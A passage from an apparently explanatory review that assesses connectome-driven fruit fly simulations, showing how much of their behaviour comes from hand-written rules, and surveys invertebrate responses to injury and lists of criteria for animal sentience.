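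Andregg has also argued that uploading comes in degrees. That may be true, but if a brain model with some of the right wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu and colleagues had made one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body. Uploading an animal usually means copying that individual, which is grade 5 on the scale used earlier. Eon's account includes no comparison between the virtual fly and real flies, so it doesn't establish that the virtual fly reaches even grade 1.

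### Adding the nerve cord

Minnick and colleagues used a map that includes the nerve cord, where the motor neurons for the legs are, so one can follow a signal from a sense organ to a leg. They used Shiu and colleagues' settings and first tested the network without a body.

They chose 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. For each one, they stimulated the neurons at the start of the pathway and measured the firing of a known target. They compared this with a rewired control, which kept each neuron's number of connections and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, but shuffled its partners. The criteria, written in advance, were that the target had to respond, the response had to shrink by more than half in the control, and the response had to fit what the pathway does in a real fly.

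| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Passed (7) | Sugar on the mouthparts drives MN9; bitter suppresses that response; the looming detectors LPLC2 drive the escape neuron, alone or together with LC4 (two tests); the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3 send more drive to the legs on their own side (two tests); DNg12, which triggers grooming, drives the front legs |
| Passed in part (4) | The escape neuron drives the jump muscle's motor neuron only through an added connection; DNa01 steers only with background activity, and only from the left; DNp09 lowers the drive to the legs instead of starting a walk, and only with background activity; MDN, the command to walk backward, drives the legs, but the model can't show in which direction |
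| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs; LC4 alone at a low firing rate; LC16, which makes flies retreat from something they see; LC10a, a courtship pathway that worked equally well when rewired |

In this model, a pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input synapses. The pathway from sugar-sensing neurons on the legs failed because it supplied only 0.02% of MN9's input synapses.

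Two of the seven passes are weaker than they look. Activating DNa02 on one side of a real fly shortens the steps of the legs on that side, so the fly turns that way. In the silent network, DNa02 increased the drive to those legs, which met the written criterion. But more drive means longer steps in the simulated body, so the fly would turn the wrong way. When the team gave every neuron a little background activity, DNa02 reduced the drive on its own side, as in the animal, but the result just missed the threshold they had set.

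### Where the odour navigation came from

Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Every 50 milliseconds, the odour at the antennae set the firing rates of the smell neurons, and the output of the leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's steps. NeuroMechFly's own walking controller still coordinated the legs.

Twenty simulated flies each searched nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources in total, most of them behind walls. The flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the sources, and the rewired flies reached 18%. Flies without a mushroom body, the part of the brain that learns about smells, reached 11%. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

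The network's main contribution to this result was a single number, which the team calls the valence:

valence = (A − B) / N

A and B are the spike counts of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach and avoidance, and N is a fixed scaling factor. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the two sides of the head and shortened the steps on the side where it was stronger, which turned the fly towards the source. The step size on that side was multiplied by

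1 − 0.8 × |e| × valence

where e is the strength of the odour difference, from −1 to 1. With the real wiring, the valence averaged 1.41, enough to shorten the steps to the permitted minimum of 30%. With the rewired network it was 0.11, which could shorten them by no more than 9%. The rewired fly could therefore barely turn, whatever else its network was doing.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt this simulation from the published description and tested the rule. With the rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 of the 32 sources, the same as a random walk. With the valence fixed at 1, the real network reached 23.5 sources, a rewired one reached 22.9, and one without most of the mushroom body reached 24.8.

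The rebuild's unmodified fly reached 22.8 sources, compared with 30.25 for the original, so the rebuild missed the standard of fidelity that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. But Minnick and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. In an arena with three sources, their flies without a mushroom body reached none, but reached all three when the team held the valence at its normal value. Rewired flies reached an average of 2.55. The team acknowledges that these results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

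The rewired control still shows that the real wiring matters for carrying odour signals to the approach neurons, which is a simpler task than navigation. Odours strongly activate these neurons through several layers of real connections, and scrambling those connections mostly removes the signal. Even this result may depend on the scaling. When Muñoz Arias ran the male map and recalculated N for each network, the rewired fly kept a high valence and reached more sources than the fly with the real wiring.

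### What the wiring does without help

Muñoz Arias ran both the female and male maps in simulated bodies and labelled every stand-in to make clear which behaviours came from the wiring. Muñoz Arias also compared actuators, including simulated muscles, springs and electric motors.

Three functions needed no stand-in. Sugar on the mouthparts made the fly extend its proboscis in every run with either map. When something pushed a leg joint, a reflex activated the motor neurons that resist the push in 39 of 40 combinations of map and actuator. The leg circuits also produced a rhythm, but only after Muñoz Arias replaced the spiking neurons with units whose firing rates vary smoothly. With spiking neurons, at most 5% of 4,320 runs showed a rhythm.

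However, the wiring couldn't hold the fly up. Its body stayed 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres high, the height of a limp fly, whereas a standing fly is at least 1.1 millimetres high. When all six legs were on the ground, they moved without coordination and the fly tipped over. The fly needed NeuroMechFly's controller to walk, although descending neurons in the connectome could signal to the controller when to walk and turn.

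Flight produced a similar result. Spikes from the motor neurons made a simulated flight muscle beat the wings by itself, with enough force to lift the fly. But in free flight, the fly tipped past 45° within 28 to 245 milliseconds. It flew steadily only with the trained flight controller from Vaxenburg and colleagues' model. Activating one descending neuron then turned it at about 400° a second, towards the side that a probe of the wiring had predicted.

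Muñoz Arias suggests several reasons for the lack of coordination. Synapse counts are only a rough guide to the strength of connections, and the model lacks neuromodulators, learning and most gap junctions. The simulated body may also be wrong. In free flight, any rotation slows by half within about half a wingbeat, compared with about two wingbeats in real flies, which changes what is needed to keep the body stable.

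#### How specific the wiring has to be

Muñoz Arias used several rewired controls, each preserving different features of the map. MN9 stopped responding to sugar when connections were shuffled without regard to cell type, but kept responding when they were shuffled only among cells of the same type. It almost stopped responding when each cell kept its partners but the synapse counts were shuffled. Feeding therefore depends on which cell types connect and how strongly, and much less on which individual cells connect.

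The resistance reflex depended more on the exact wiring, and in most of the tests even shuffling connections within cell types weakened it. Some of these comparisons used only five rewired networks, so the real network will fall outside their range by chance one time in three. Muñoz Arias therefore relies on results that agree across several shuffles or both maps.

Simulations on the two maps produced the same results for feeding, the reflex and some of the flight commands, but differed on much else. With only one animal of each sex, it is hard to tell why. Firing rates are even less certain. On the female map, with the same weight per synapse, MN9 fired about 20 times a second in response to strong sugar input in Muñoz Arias's simulation, but 1.9 times a second in Minnick and colleagues'.

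Muñoz Arias cites two 2026 preprints by other researchers who are cataloguing what a connectome can do in a body. Aldunate Rodríguez lists behaviours that do and do not emerge from the male map. Amandeep runs both maps in a walking body and compares them with several levels of rewired control.

### Training the connectome to walk

Training is one way to get coordinated walking from a connectome. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* describes FlyGM, an artificial neural network that uses the brain's connections as its structure. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage. Training leaves the connections fixed but adjusts how the neurons respond, how the senses feed into them and how their output becomes movement. The network first learned to imitate an existing walking controller, then improved through reinforcement learning. It could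 start walking, keep a steady gait and turn, and a separately trained version flew.

On the sharpest turns tested, FlyGM's heading was off by 8.3° on average, compared with 13.6° for the rewired network and 125° for a completely random network. But the comparison favoured the real wiring, because only FlyGM kept the synapse counts and signs. Without them, FlyGM's error rose to 11.0°. When the team also removed the trained settings for individual neurons, the error rose to 13.2°, about the same as for the rewired network, which still had such settings.

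FlyGM treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory. In a fly it can be either. About 24% of the brain's neurons appear to use glutamate, and the two models assign these neurons opposite signs. FlyGM still walks well, perhaps because training can compensate for wrong signs. This is another reason to doubt that FlyGM uses the fly's own mechanism.

### Responses to threat and harm

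These simulations include four responses that help a real fly avoid harm. In most of them, simulated neurons detected the threat and engineered parts carried out the response.

| Response | What the simulated neurons did | What stand-ins and written rules did |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a looming object | Activated the escape neuron | Detected the signal and stopped the walk |
| Retreat from a touch on the antenna | Activated the command to walk backward | Moved the legs |
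| Rejection of bitter food | Suppressed the feeding motor neuron | Nothing, because the tests used no body |
| Learned avoidance of an odour | Changed the valence from positive to negative | Supplied the punishment signal and turned the fly away |

#### Looming

As an object approaches, its image on the fly's eye expands. Neurons that detect this expansion activate the giant fibre, a descending neuron whose spike triggers a fast take-off. In Minnick and colleagues' network, stimulating the expansion-detecting LPLC2 neurons made the giant fibre fire at about 45 spikes a second, but it did not fire in rewired controls.

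The signal then stopped before it reached the jump muscle. In a real fly, gap junctions help connect the giant fibre to the muscle's motor neuron, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. There were 13 of these between the two neurons, too few to carry the signal. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded. With 208, it responded to every spike.

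Muñoz Arias used simulated eyes to test responses to approaching objects. With the male map, a disc expanding on one side of the walking fly made the giant fibre on that side fire 114 to 123 times a second. A stand-in that detected pairs of spikes signalled take-off in all 16 runs under each of 12 conditions. It never signalled take-off for a receding disc, and did so at most once for a still one. The female map never produced the signal, though its left visual system is incomplete.

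The male fly's response was less selective when all its senses were active. A rotating drum, which posed no threat, also triggered the take-off signal in 18 of 20 runs. Shuffling connections within cell types or shuffling synapse counts never eliminated the response to looming, so the response doesn't depend on those details. However, some of the networks with shuffled counts also signalled take-off when there was no threat. The fly never took off in any run because its simulated body can walk but not fly.

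Minnick and colleagues also used the looming signal to keep their fly away from walls, with a written rule that converted the signal into a turn. Without the signal, the fly spent an average of 233 time steps against the wall in a test arena, compared with none when it had the signal.

#### Touch

When Muñoz Arias touched one antenna of the stationary male fly with a simulated probe, it backed away in 27 of 32 runs. If the fly was already walking under a moderate command, it stopped or nearly stopped, and under a strong command it only slowed down. The response depended on what the fly was doing, though nobody had written a rule for that. The female fly did not back away or slow down.

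Minnick and colleagues tested a related response by activating descending neurons that the connectome's makers had labelled as a threat-response cluster. This slowed the walking fly by 5.1 millimetres a second but made rewired flies speed up. The slowing required background input from the smell neurons. Without it, the fly with the original wiring sped up too.

#### Bitter taste

Rejecting bitter food has the best experimental support of the four. In Shiu and colleagues' model, activating bitter-sensing neurons along with sugar-sensing ones suppressed MN9. Minnick and colleagues found the same with their larger network, although they had predicted in writing that it would fail.

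The brain model also predicted that taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e, which respond to low salt, would discourage feeding, though less strongly than bitter-sensing neurons. Researchers had previously thought the Ir94e neurons attracted flies. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate these neurons in real flies. The flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, whereas activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both. This is grade 3 evidence because the model predicted the effect of an intervention before anyone had tried it. The prediction depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory in the model, neither type of neuron suppressed feeding.

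#### Learned avoidance

A real fly can learn to avoid an odour that came with punishment. The odour activates some of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which connect to output neurons for approach and avoidance. Punishment activates dopamine neurons, whose dopamine weakens connections from the active Kenyon cells. This shifts the balance of output towards avoidance.

Minnick and colleagues applied a similar rule to 8,377 of these connections. While a punishment signal was on, each connection weakened in proportion to the recent activity of its Kenyon cell multiplied by the activity of its output neuron. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour source before training, but none did after six training episodes of six seconds each. Instead, they turned away and typically came no closer than about 20 millimetres. Training lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, and one episode was enough to produce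 that drop.

With the connectome as read, the flies had not learned anything specific to the odour. When the team gave the punishment signal without the odour, the flies avoided the odour just as strongly afterwards. The cause was an error in the smell circuit, where a loop of neurons kept about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells active whether or not there was a smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of them. The team cut the output of one class of neurons in the loop to 15% of its original strength. After this change, punishment with the odour made all 20 flies avoid the odour, and punishment alone had no effect on whether they reached it.

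The result also depended on how the team read the mushroom body's output. When they added up the spikes of all its output neurons, instead of subtracting the avoidance neurons' spikes from the approach neurons' spikes, 19 or 20 of the 20 trained flies still went to the source. Subtracting is more realistic because the two groups have opposite effects in real flies. But the team wrote by hand the rule that made the fly turn away when the valence was negative, and they switched on the punishment signal themselves. Nothing in the simulated world harmed the fly, and its dopamine neurons did not produce the signal.

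#### Heat and injury

Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways, none of which begins with heat or injury. Muñoz Arias's simulated sensors cover joint position, load, touch, taste, smell, air movement and light, and the senses Eon describes for its fly are taste, smell, touch and vision. A hot patch on the floor would therefore have no effect on any of these three simulated flies.

The maps of the brain and nerve cord make such a test possible. If modellers can identify the heat-sensitive neurons that Jones and colleagues studied, they can activate those neurons in the simulation and see whether the descending neurons for walking respond. If they then cut the connections at the neck, an accurate model should lose the command to walk but keep the local leg movements, as headless flies do. The lasting avoidance would probably be harder to reproduce, because the untrained networks have no learning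 rule linking heat to a place.

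## What small animals do when they are harmed

None of the simulated flies that run on a connectome can sense heat or injury. Real animals do much more than flinch when harmed, and a modeller would need to know these behaviours to add the missing senses and check the result. The table lists the main ones, roughly from simple to complex, and what each would require of the simulated fly on its hot patch.

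| Behaviour | What the simulated fly would have to do |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Lift its foot off the patch |
| Directed escape | Leave in a direction that depends on where the heat touches it |
| Heightened sensitivity | Flee, for days after an injury, from warmth that it used to ignore |
| Learned avoidance | Stay away from the place, or from a smell that came with the heat |
| Tending or guarding a wound | Groom the burnt foot more than the others |
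| Motivational trade-off | Cross the patch for rich food but not for poor food |
| Response to drugs | Do less of all this under a painkiller, and perhaps seek the painkiller out when injured |

Researchers have studied different items in this table in different species, so the table is a composite. A simulated fly should match what flies do, which may not include every item.

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, distinguish between reactive and anticipatory systems, which helps to explain the order. In a reactive system, a fixed rule links the animal's state to its action, although repeated stimulation may shift the rule's thresholds. An anticipatory system predicts the results of several possible actions and compares them on a common scale. Withdrawal, escape and heightened sensitivity need only a reactive system. Trade-offs are more likely to need an anticipatory one, but a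 reactive system can produce simple trade-offs if one signal raises the threshold for responding to another.

### Withdrawal and escape

*Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees* describes an experiment in which researchers applied increasing heat to 226 honeybees and counted how many extended their stings by reflex. The share rose from 17% to 96%, while harmless touches between the heat applications produced the response in only 12 or 13% of the bees. If every simulated bee had the same fixed threshold, the share would jump from none to all. Giving each bee its own threshold would reproduce the gradual rise, but so would making each bee's response partly random.

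Fruit fly larvae have a more elaborate escape. Parasitic wasps pierce their skin to lay eggs, and *Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023) cites an estimate that more than 60% of larvae fall victim to them. *Feedback inhibition by a descending GABAergic neuron regulates timing of escape behavior* describes how a larva defends itself by bending abruptly, rolling sideways and then crawling away fast.

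A hot probe on the abdomen makes a larva roll. Between 38 and 42 °C the larva takes a while to start, and between 42 and 52 °C it rolls at once and keeps going. Above 54 °C it rarely pulls away at all, so a model in which the response always grew with temperature would be wrong at the highest temperatures. The response also depends on where the larva is harmed. When researchers press a stiff filament against the middle of the body, the larva tends to roll. Pressure on the head usually makes it freeze and then crawl backward, and pressure on the tail makes it crawl forward.

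In *The motor pattern of rolling escape locomotion in Drosophila larvae*, He, Borjon and Tracey (2026) used light to trigger rolling in engineered larvae while filming their muscle activity. Rolling consistently used 11 of the 30 muscles in each half of a body segment, and sometimes used another eight. The muscles became active in a completely different order than in forward or backward crawling, so rolling is not a modified crawl.

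#### The larva's escape circuit

Biologists have mapped much of this circuit by studying the larva's connectome and switching neurons on or off in living larvae. It begins with sensory neurons called C4da, whose branches cover the whole body wall. They fire strongly above 38 °C and also respond to harsh pressure, acids and intense short-wavelength light.

C4da neurons connect to several types of neuron in the nerve cord, including Basin, DnB, A08n and Wave. Activating Basin, DnB or A08n neurons makes a larva roll, and silencing them suppresses rolling. All four types connect indirectly to a pair of neurons called Goro, which trigger rolling when active. DnB and Wave can also act through neurons closer to the muscles, bypassing Goro.

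The wiring explains some details of the behaviour. Basin neurons also receive signals from vibration sensors, and activating these sensors together with C4da makes rolling more likely. Wave neurons near the front of the abdomen make the larva crawl backward, while those farther back make it crawl forward, which fits the way the larva's response depends on where it is touched.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* points out that the circuits within the body segments are enough to drive the movements. The brain receives signals from these circuits and can modify the behaviour through neurons that run back down to the body. Researchers know less about how the nervous system restrains the response. One inhibitory neuron descending from the brain helps time the sequence of bending, rolling and crawling. Serotonin also weakens the signal from C4da neurons to the neurons they connect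 to, and this feedback makes larvae raised on food containing noxious chemicals roll less.

A modeller therefore has many interventions to test, and a model built from the wiring alone would probably get at least one wrong. The neuron DP-ilp7 doesn't trigger rolling, but it releases a neuropeptide that the larva needs to roll in response to harsh pressure. The larva can roll away from heat without this neuropeptide. A model without neuropeptides would miss the difference.

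### Heightened sensitivity after injury

Injury can make an animal react to a stimulus it would normally ignore (allodynia). It can also make the animal react more strongly to a stimulus that is already noxious (hyperalgesia).

In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, researchers amputated the right middle leg of adult fruit flies and later put the flies on a plate at 38 °C, which intact flies mostly tolerate. The injured flies also tolerated it for the first two days, but by the fifth day they were trying to escape. The effect peaked at about a week and lasted more than three weeks. Their response to 42 °C didn't change, so they had allodynia without hyperalgesia.

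The team traced the hypersensitivity to the nerve cord, which had lost about 40% of its inhibitory neurons that use the transmitter GABA. When they prevented these neurons from dying, the flies didn't become hypersensitive. Even uninjured flies tried to escape at 38 °C when the team made their heat-sensing neurons less responsive to GABA. Signals from the leg's sensory neurons killed the inhibitory neurons, and blocking those signals prevented the loss.

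This detailed mechanism is hard to reproduce in current connectome models because their neurons never die. A modeller could crudely imitate it by deleting 40% of the inhibitory neurons in a simulated nerve cord, then check whether milder heat triggers escape. The real process may also involve cells that a model of neurons leaves out. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* (2026) found the same hypersensitivity in flies after amputation and linked it to calcium signals in astrocytes, which support neurons.

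In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) divided 300 black garden ants into three groups. They cut off one foot in the first group, burned the same foot in the second and only handled the third. Four days later, they warmed the ants step by step. The ants that had lost a foot began to walk faster at 36 °C, and the handled ants at 38 °C.

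The results for the burned ants were mixed. They began to spend more time moving at 38 °C, compared with 40 °C for the handled ants, but their speed didn't increase until 40 °C. Thirty of the 100 burned ants died within four days, compared with 13 of the handled ants. The burns may have damaged the ants' ability to walk, which would hide any extra sensitivity to heat.

A simulation would also need a way for the sensitivity to fade. In a common test on fruit fly larvae, researchers damage the skin with ultraviolet light, then touch the larva a day later with probes at 41 and 45 °C. *Drosophila Insulin receptor regulates the persistence of injury-induced nociceptive sensitization* (Im, Patel and colleagues, 2018) found that larvae without a normal insulin receptor became hypersensitive as usual but did not recover as other larvae do.

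An injury can make an animal more sensitive to touch without making its sensory neurons more responsive. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes hornworm caterpillars, which swing their heads and strike at whatever pinches them. For at least 19 hours after one hard pinch, a much lighter touch was enough to provoke a strike. Sensory neurons from the pinched area responded no more than before, but activity had increased farther along, in the nerves between the caterpillar's ganglia.

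### Insects that carry on as usual

Other observations suggest that insects take little notice of injury. In the best known, a locust kept feeding while a praying mantis ate it. According to *Organic Edible Insects*, the researchers who described this in 1984 concluded that insects can't feel pain, at least not as vertebrates do. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) mention similar reports of insects that walked, fed and mated normally after injury, but point out that these are anecdotes without measurements.

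Measurements partly support the anecdotes. A week after losing a leg, the fruit flies moved at the same average speed as intact flies, so a simulated fly that was still slow after a week would be less accurate. But the same flies tried to escape a temperature that didn't bother intact ones. Someone who watched only their walking would have concluded that the injury had no lasting effect.

Some injured insects move differently. Vorjans and her co-authors saw 43% of burned ants limping after 20 minutes and 20% after a day, compared with 3% of ants that were handled but not burned at both times. The people scoring the limps knew which ants had burns, which may have influenced their judgement.

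### Learning to avoid harm

*Shock avoidance by discrimination learning* describes a test of 90 shore crabs, which normally hide from bright light. Each crab could choose between two dark shelters at opposite ends of a bright tank. It received an electric shock every five seconds in one shelter and none in the other.

A shock in the first trial did not affect the next choice, and most crabs went back to the shelter they had just used. After a shock in the second trial, they were more likely to switch. Over ten trials, fewer crabs chose the shock shelter, and a growing share of those that entered it came out into the light. No crab left the safe shelter.

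The researchers then turned some of the crabs around before releasing them. These crabs typically walked to the shelter where they had received shocks. They had learned whether to go left or right, but not which shelter was dangerous. A simulated crab that stored a map of the tank would match the real crabs throughout the ten trials, but after being turned around it would walk to the safe shelter, unlike the real crabs.

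The result also depends on the procedure. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, reports that shore crabs given access to only one shelter at a time didn't avoid the shock shelter when later given a choice. Other crustaceans learned faster. In marbled crayfish, a single shock reversed a preference for blue light, and three shocks produced avoidance that lasted 48 hours. Cooling the crayfish or blocking their production of new proteins prevented the long-lasting memory.

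Fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour after a single trial that pairs it with electric shocks, and they still avoid it a day later. This learning depends on the mushroom body, the circuit that Minnick and colleagues trained in simulation. Learning to avoid a place is a separate problem for a modeller, because the simulated fly has to recognise where it is.

### Tending and guarding wounds

Gibbons and colleagues tested whether bumblebees tend an injured part of the body. They touched one antenna of some bees with a probe heated to 65 °C, touched one antenna of others with an unheated probe, and did not touch the antennae of the rest. They filmed each of the 82 bees for 25 minutes.

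In the first two minutes, bees touched on one antenna with the hot probe groomed that antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other for 0.75 seconds. With the unheated probe, the averages were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the whole 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the probe was hot. The extra grooming due to heat was therefore brief, and a simulated bee that kept it up for 25 minutes would not match the real bees' behaviour.

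Larger animals protect injuries too. Rainbow trout injected with a noxious substance rub the injected area against the gravel and the sides of the tank. Edible crabs that have lost a claw hold the remaining one over the wound when they compete with other crabs. Asian shore crabs injected with formalin in one claw rubbed that claw, used it less when walking and held it against their shells. A fifth of them shed the claw, while none of the control crabs did.

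Nobody has mapped the neural circuit bees use to groom an injury. Signals from a heated antenna go to the antennal lobe, a part of the brain, so the response probably involves the brain. The circuit fruit flies use to groom their antennae after a touch would be a reasonable starting point for a model, but nobody knows whether heat activates the same neurons.

Some roughly aimed movements don't need a brain. In old experiments on frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords, the legs moved in the general direction of an irritated spot. Gibbons and her co-authors reply that these movements were not aimed precisely at the spot, and that the experiments lacked controls and proper measurements. To compare a simulation with a bee, researchers would need to measure where the legs land as well as how long the grooming lasts.

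### Trading harm against other goals

Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens with empty snail shells and prefer some kinds of shell to others. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Elwood (2025) describes how he and Mirjam Appel wired shells to give the crabs electric shocks. As the voltage rose, crabs in both kinds of shell first flinched at the same level, but they abandoned the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In another experiment, the crabs received ten shocks of the same strength, 20 seconds apart, and more of them left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

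The flinch therefore didn't depend on the shell, but leaving did. A simulated crab would need to reproduce both results. Crabs were also less likely to leave their shells when they could smell a predator in the water, but those that left did so at about the same voltage with or without the smell.

Shocks also changed the crabs' behaviour a day later. When Elwood and Appel offered crabs a new shell 24 hours after the shocks, those that had been shocked probed it fewer times with their claws. They seemed to value their old shells less than before. After such a long delay, this can't be a reflex to the shock.

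In 2024, Barr and Elwood gave shore crabs a dark shelter that delivered shocks of 0, 6 or 12 volts, and varied the brightness of the light outside it. After 15 trials, the crabs were most willing to enter the shelter when the shocks were weak and the light outside was strong. Unlike the hermit crabs, they had to decide before the shock, using what they remembered of earlier ones.

Bumblebees also rely on memory. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between four colour-marked feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. They then heated the first two feeders to 55 °C.

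When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced the hot feeders' share of bees' feeding visits from 50% to 30%. Bees used the hot feeders more when the cool ones held weaker solutions. By the end of the experiment, the rate at which bees landed on feeders without drinking had fallen by more than half, so they had learned to use the colours or positions instead of testing each feeder. The evidence that bees traded off heat against sugar was significant but not overwhelming, with a p-value of 0.039, only a little below the usual limit of 0.05.

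Trade-offs are a demanding test of a simulation's behaviour, though critics question what they reveal about feeling. A good simulation should reproduce the whole curve relating the amount of heat to the extra sugar needed to offset it.

The circuits for these choices are less clear than those for escape. Gibbons and colleagues cite one study that connects a worm's choice between conflicting alternatives with a pair of neurons called AIA, and another that connects hunger with weaker responses to noxious heat in fruit flies. A neuropeptide called leucokinin regulates the effect of hunger. Neurons that release leucokinin also take part in the larva's rolling circuit, and inhibitory neurons can block rolling by silencing them. A modeller might start with this circuit, but would have to model leucokinin as well as the wiring.

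### Painkillers and self-dosing

In 2008, researchers tested whether benzocaine, a local anaesthetic, changes how prawns respond to harsh treatment of an antenna. They brushed one antenna on each of 144 glass prawns with either seawater or benzocaine. Then they put acid, caustic soda or plain water on the same antenna, or pinched it with forceps. The acid and caustic soda made the prawns groom the antenna and rub it against the tank. Benzocaine reduced both responses, but it didn't reduce the rubbing that followed a pinch.

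Two years later, another team found no extra grooming or rubbing when they brushed acid or caustic soda on the antennae of two species of shrimp and one of crayfish. Elwood, a co-author of the first study, objects that the team used only 17 to 24 animals in each analysis, chose a different acid and didn't apply the anaesthetic before the harmful chemicals. These are good reasons not to treat the second study as a failed replication. But the species also differed, and some crustaceans may not respond this way.

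A drug that makes an animal respond less to harm may be impairing its movement rather than relieving pain. Morphine made mantis shrimps and one species of crab respond less to electric shocks, and many researchers took this as a sign of pain relief. But in shore crabs it mainly stopped walking. When Barr and Elwood injected acid into a shore crab's leg, the crab rubbed the leg, held it off the ground or shed it, whether or not it had received morphine. Anyone who tests a drug on an animal, or its equivalent in a simulation, therefore needs to check whether it also affects ordinary movement.

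Other drugs have had clearer effects. Elwood's 2023 review describes crayfish that avoided the bright arms of a maze more strongly after electric shocks. The shocked crayfish had more serotonin in their brains, and injecting serotonin into unshocked crayfish also increased their avoidance. Chlordiazepoxide, which treats anxiety in humans, reduced it. *Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* (2026) reports that hissing cockroaches responded to heat by lifting their legs, trying to escape and hissing, and that gabapentin, which relieves some kinds of pain in vertebrates, altered their response.

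A modeller can imitate a local anaesthetic by silencing some simulated sensory neurons. Imitating gabapentin or serotonin is harder, because the model would need to include the molecules they act on. A program of hand-written rules simulates neither neurons nor molecules, so its programmer would have to write each drug's effect as another rule.

In self-dosing experiments, the animal chooses whether to take a painkiller. Researchers offered injured and uninjured honeybees plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine. The injured bees drank more overall but showed no greater preference for morphine. This is only weak evidence that bees don't seek pain relief, because nobody has found morphine receptors in insects, so morphine may not work as a painkiller in bees. As of 2023, Elwood knew of no study testing whether crustaceans prefer painkillers when exposed to noxious stimuli.

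### Lists of criteria

Several groups have turned such behaviours into lists of criteria for judging whether an animal might be sentient. The most influential recent list comes from Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, a report from the London School of Economics. Cephalopods include octopuses and squid, and decapods include crabs, lobsters and prawns. The eight criteria are:

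1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors for noxious stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to these regions.
4. Its own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers, change its response to harm in a way that fits with a change in pain or distress.
5. It weighs harm against reward in flexible trade-offs.
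6. It protects an injured part of its body in a flexible way.
7. It learns to associate harm with neutral stimuli, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic, for example by learning to take it.

A 1991 list of criteria for animal pain was later replaced, partly because its behavioural criteria were too easy to meet. One required only a response "functionally similar to the human response". A simple reflex could meet it, since people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel any pain.

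Birch and colleagues rated how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion. They counted high or very high confidence on seven or eight criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong evidence, and on three or four as substantial evidence. The table shows their scores for ten groups, and the score that Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues later gave bees and their relatives.

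| Animals | Criteria met | Behavioural criteria among them (5 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Protecting injuries, learning, valuing painkillers |
| True crabs | 5 | Protecting injuries, learning |
| Bees, wasps and ants (2024) | 5 | Trade-offs, protecting injuries, learning |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Learning |
| Squid | 4 | Learning |
| Hermit crabs and relatives | 3 | Protecting injuries |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | None |
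| Spiny lobsters | 2 | None |
| Caridean shrimps, including glass prawns | 2 | None |
| Nautiluses | 1 | None |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | None |

Low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. True crabs, for example, scored low on trade-offs in 2021, three years before Barr and Elwood published the test with light and shocks. Birch and colleagues didn't find good evidence that any of the ten groups fails a criterion. They had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make trade-offs, despite the shell experiments. They judged that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria and that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

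Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*, applied the same criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and cockroaches each met six criteria, one more than true crabs had. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, reported that they had evaluated more than 300 studies. Bees, wasps and ants met four criteria until the experiment on bumblebee grooming added a fifth.

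Elwood doesn't use these totals because researchers disagree about which criteria to include and how much each should count. He prefers six behavioural criteria: fast avoidance learning, anxiety, lasting changes in behaviour other than learned associations, trade-offs, attention to the injured part, and shedding a damaged limb. He gives less weight to anatomy because an animal that trades harm against other needs must have some mechanism for combining the two.

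The lists also differ on heightened sensitivity. Birch and colleagues don't count it as learning, because even animals without a central nervous system can become more sensitive after repeated stimulation. The flies that reacted to milder heat for three weeks after losing a leg would therefore not meet the learning criterion, and neither would the ants. They would meet Elwood's criterion of a lasting change in behaviour.

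## Building pain-avoidance one piece at a time

Many of the behaviours listed as criteria for sentience are easy to program. To examine what they show about an animal, one can add them to a simple program one at a time and consider after each addition whether the program might now feel something. Muehlhauser did this in an appendix to his 2017 report, using *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game he had once helped to extend.

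At each stage, Muehlhauser considers whether the game's main character is a moral patient, meaning something that matters morally for its own sake. He assumes that anything conscious is a moral patient. He is a functionalist, so he defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of, and he expects the right kind of program to be conscious.

### A puzzle-game character

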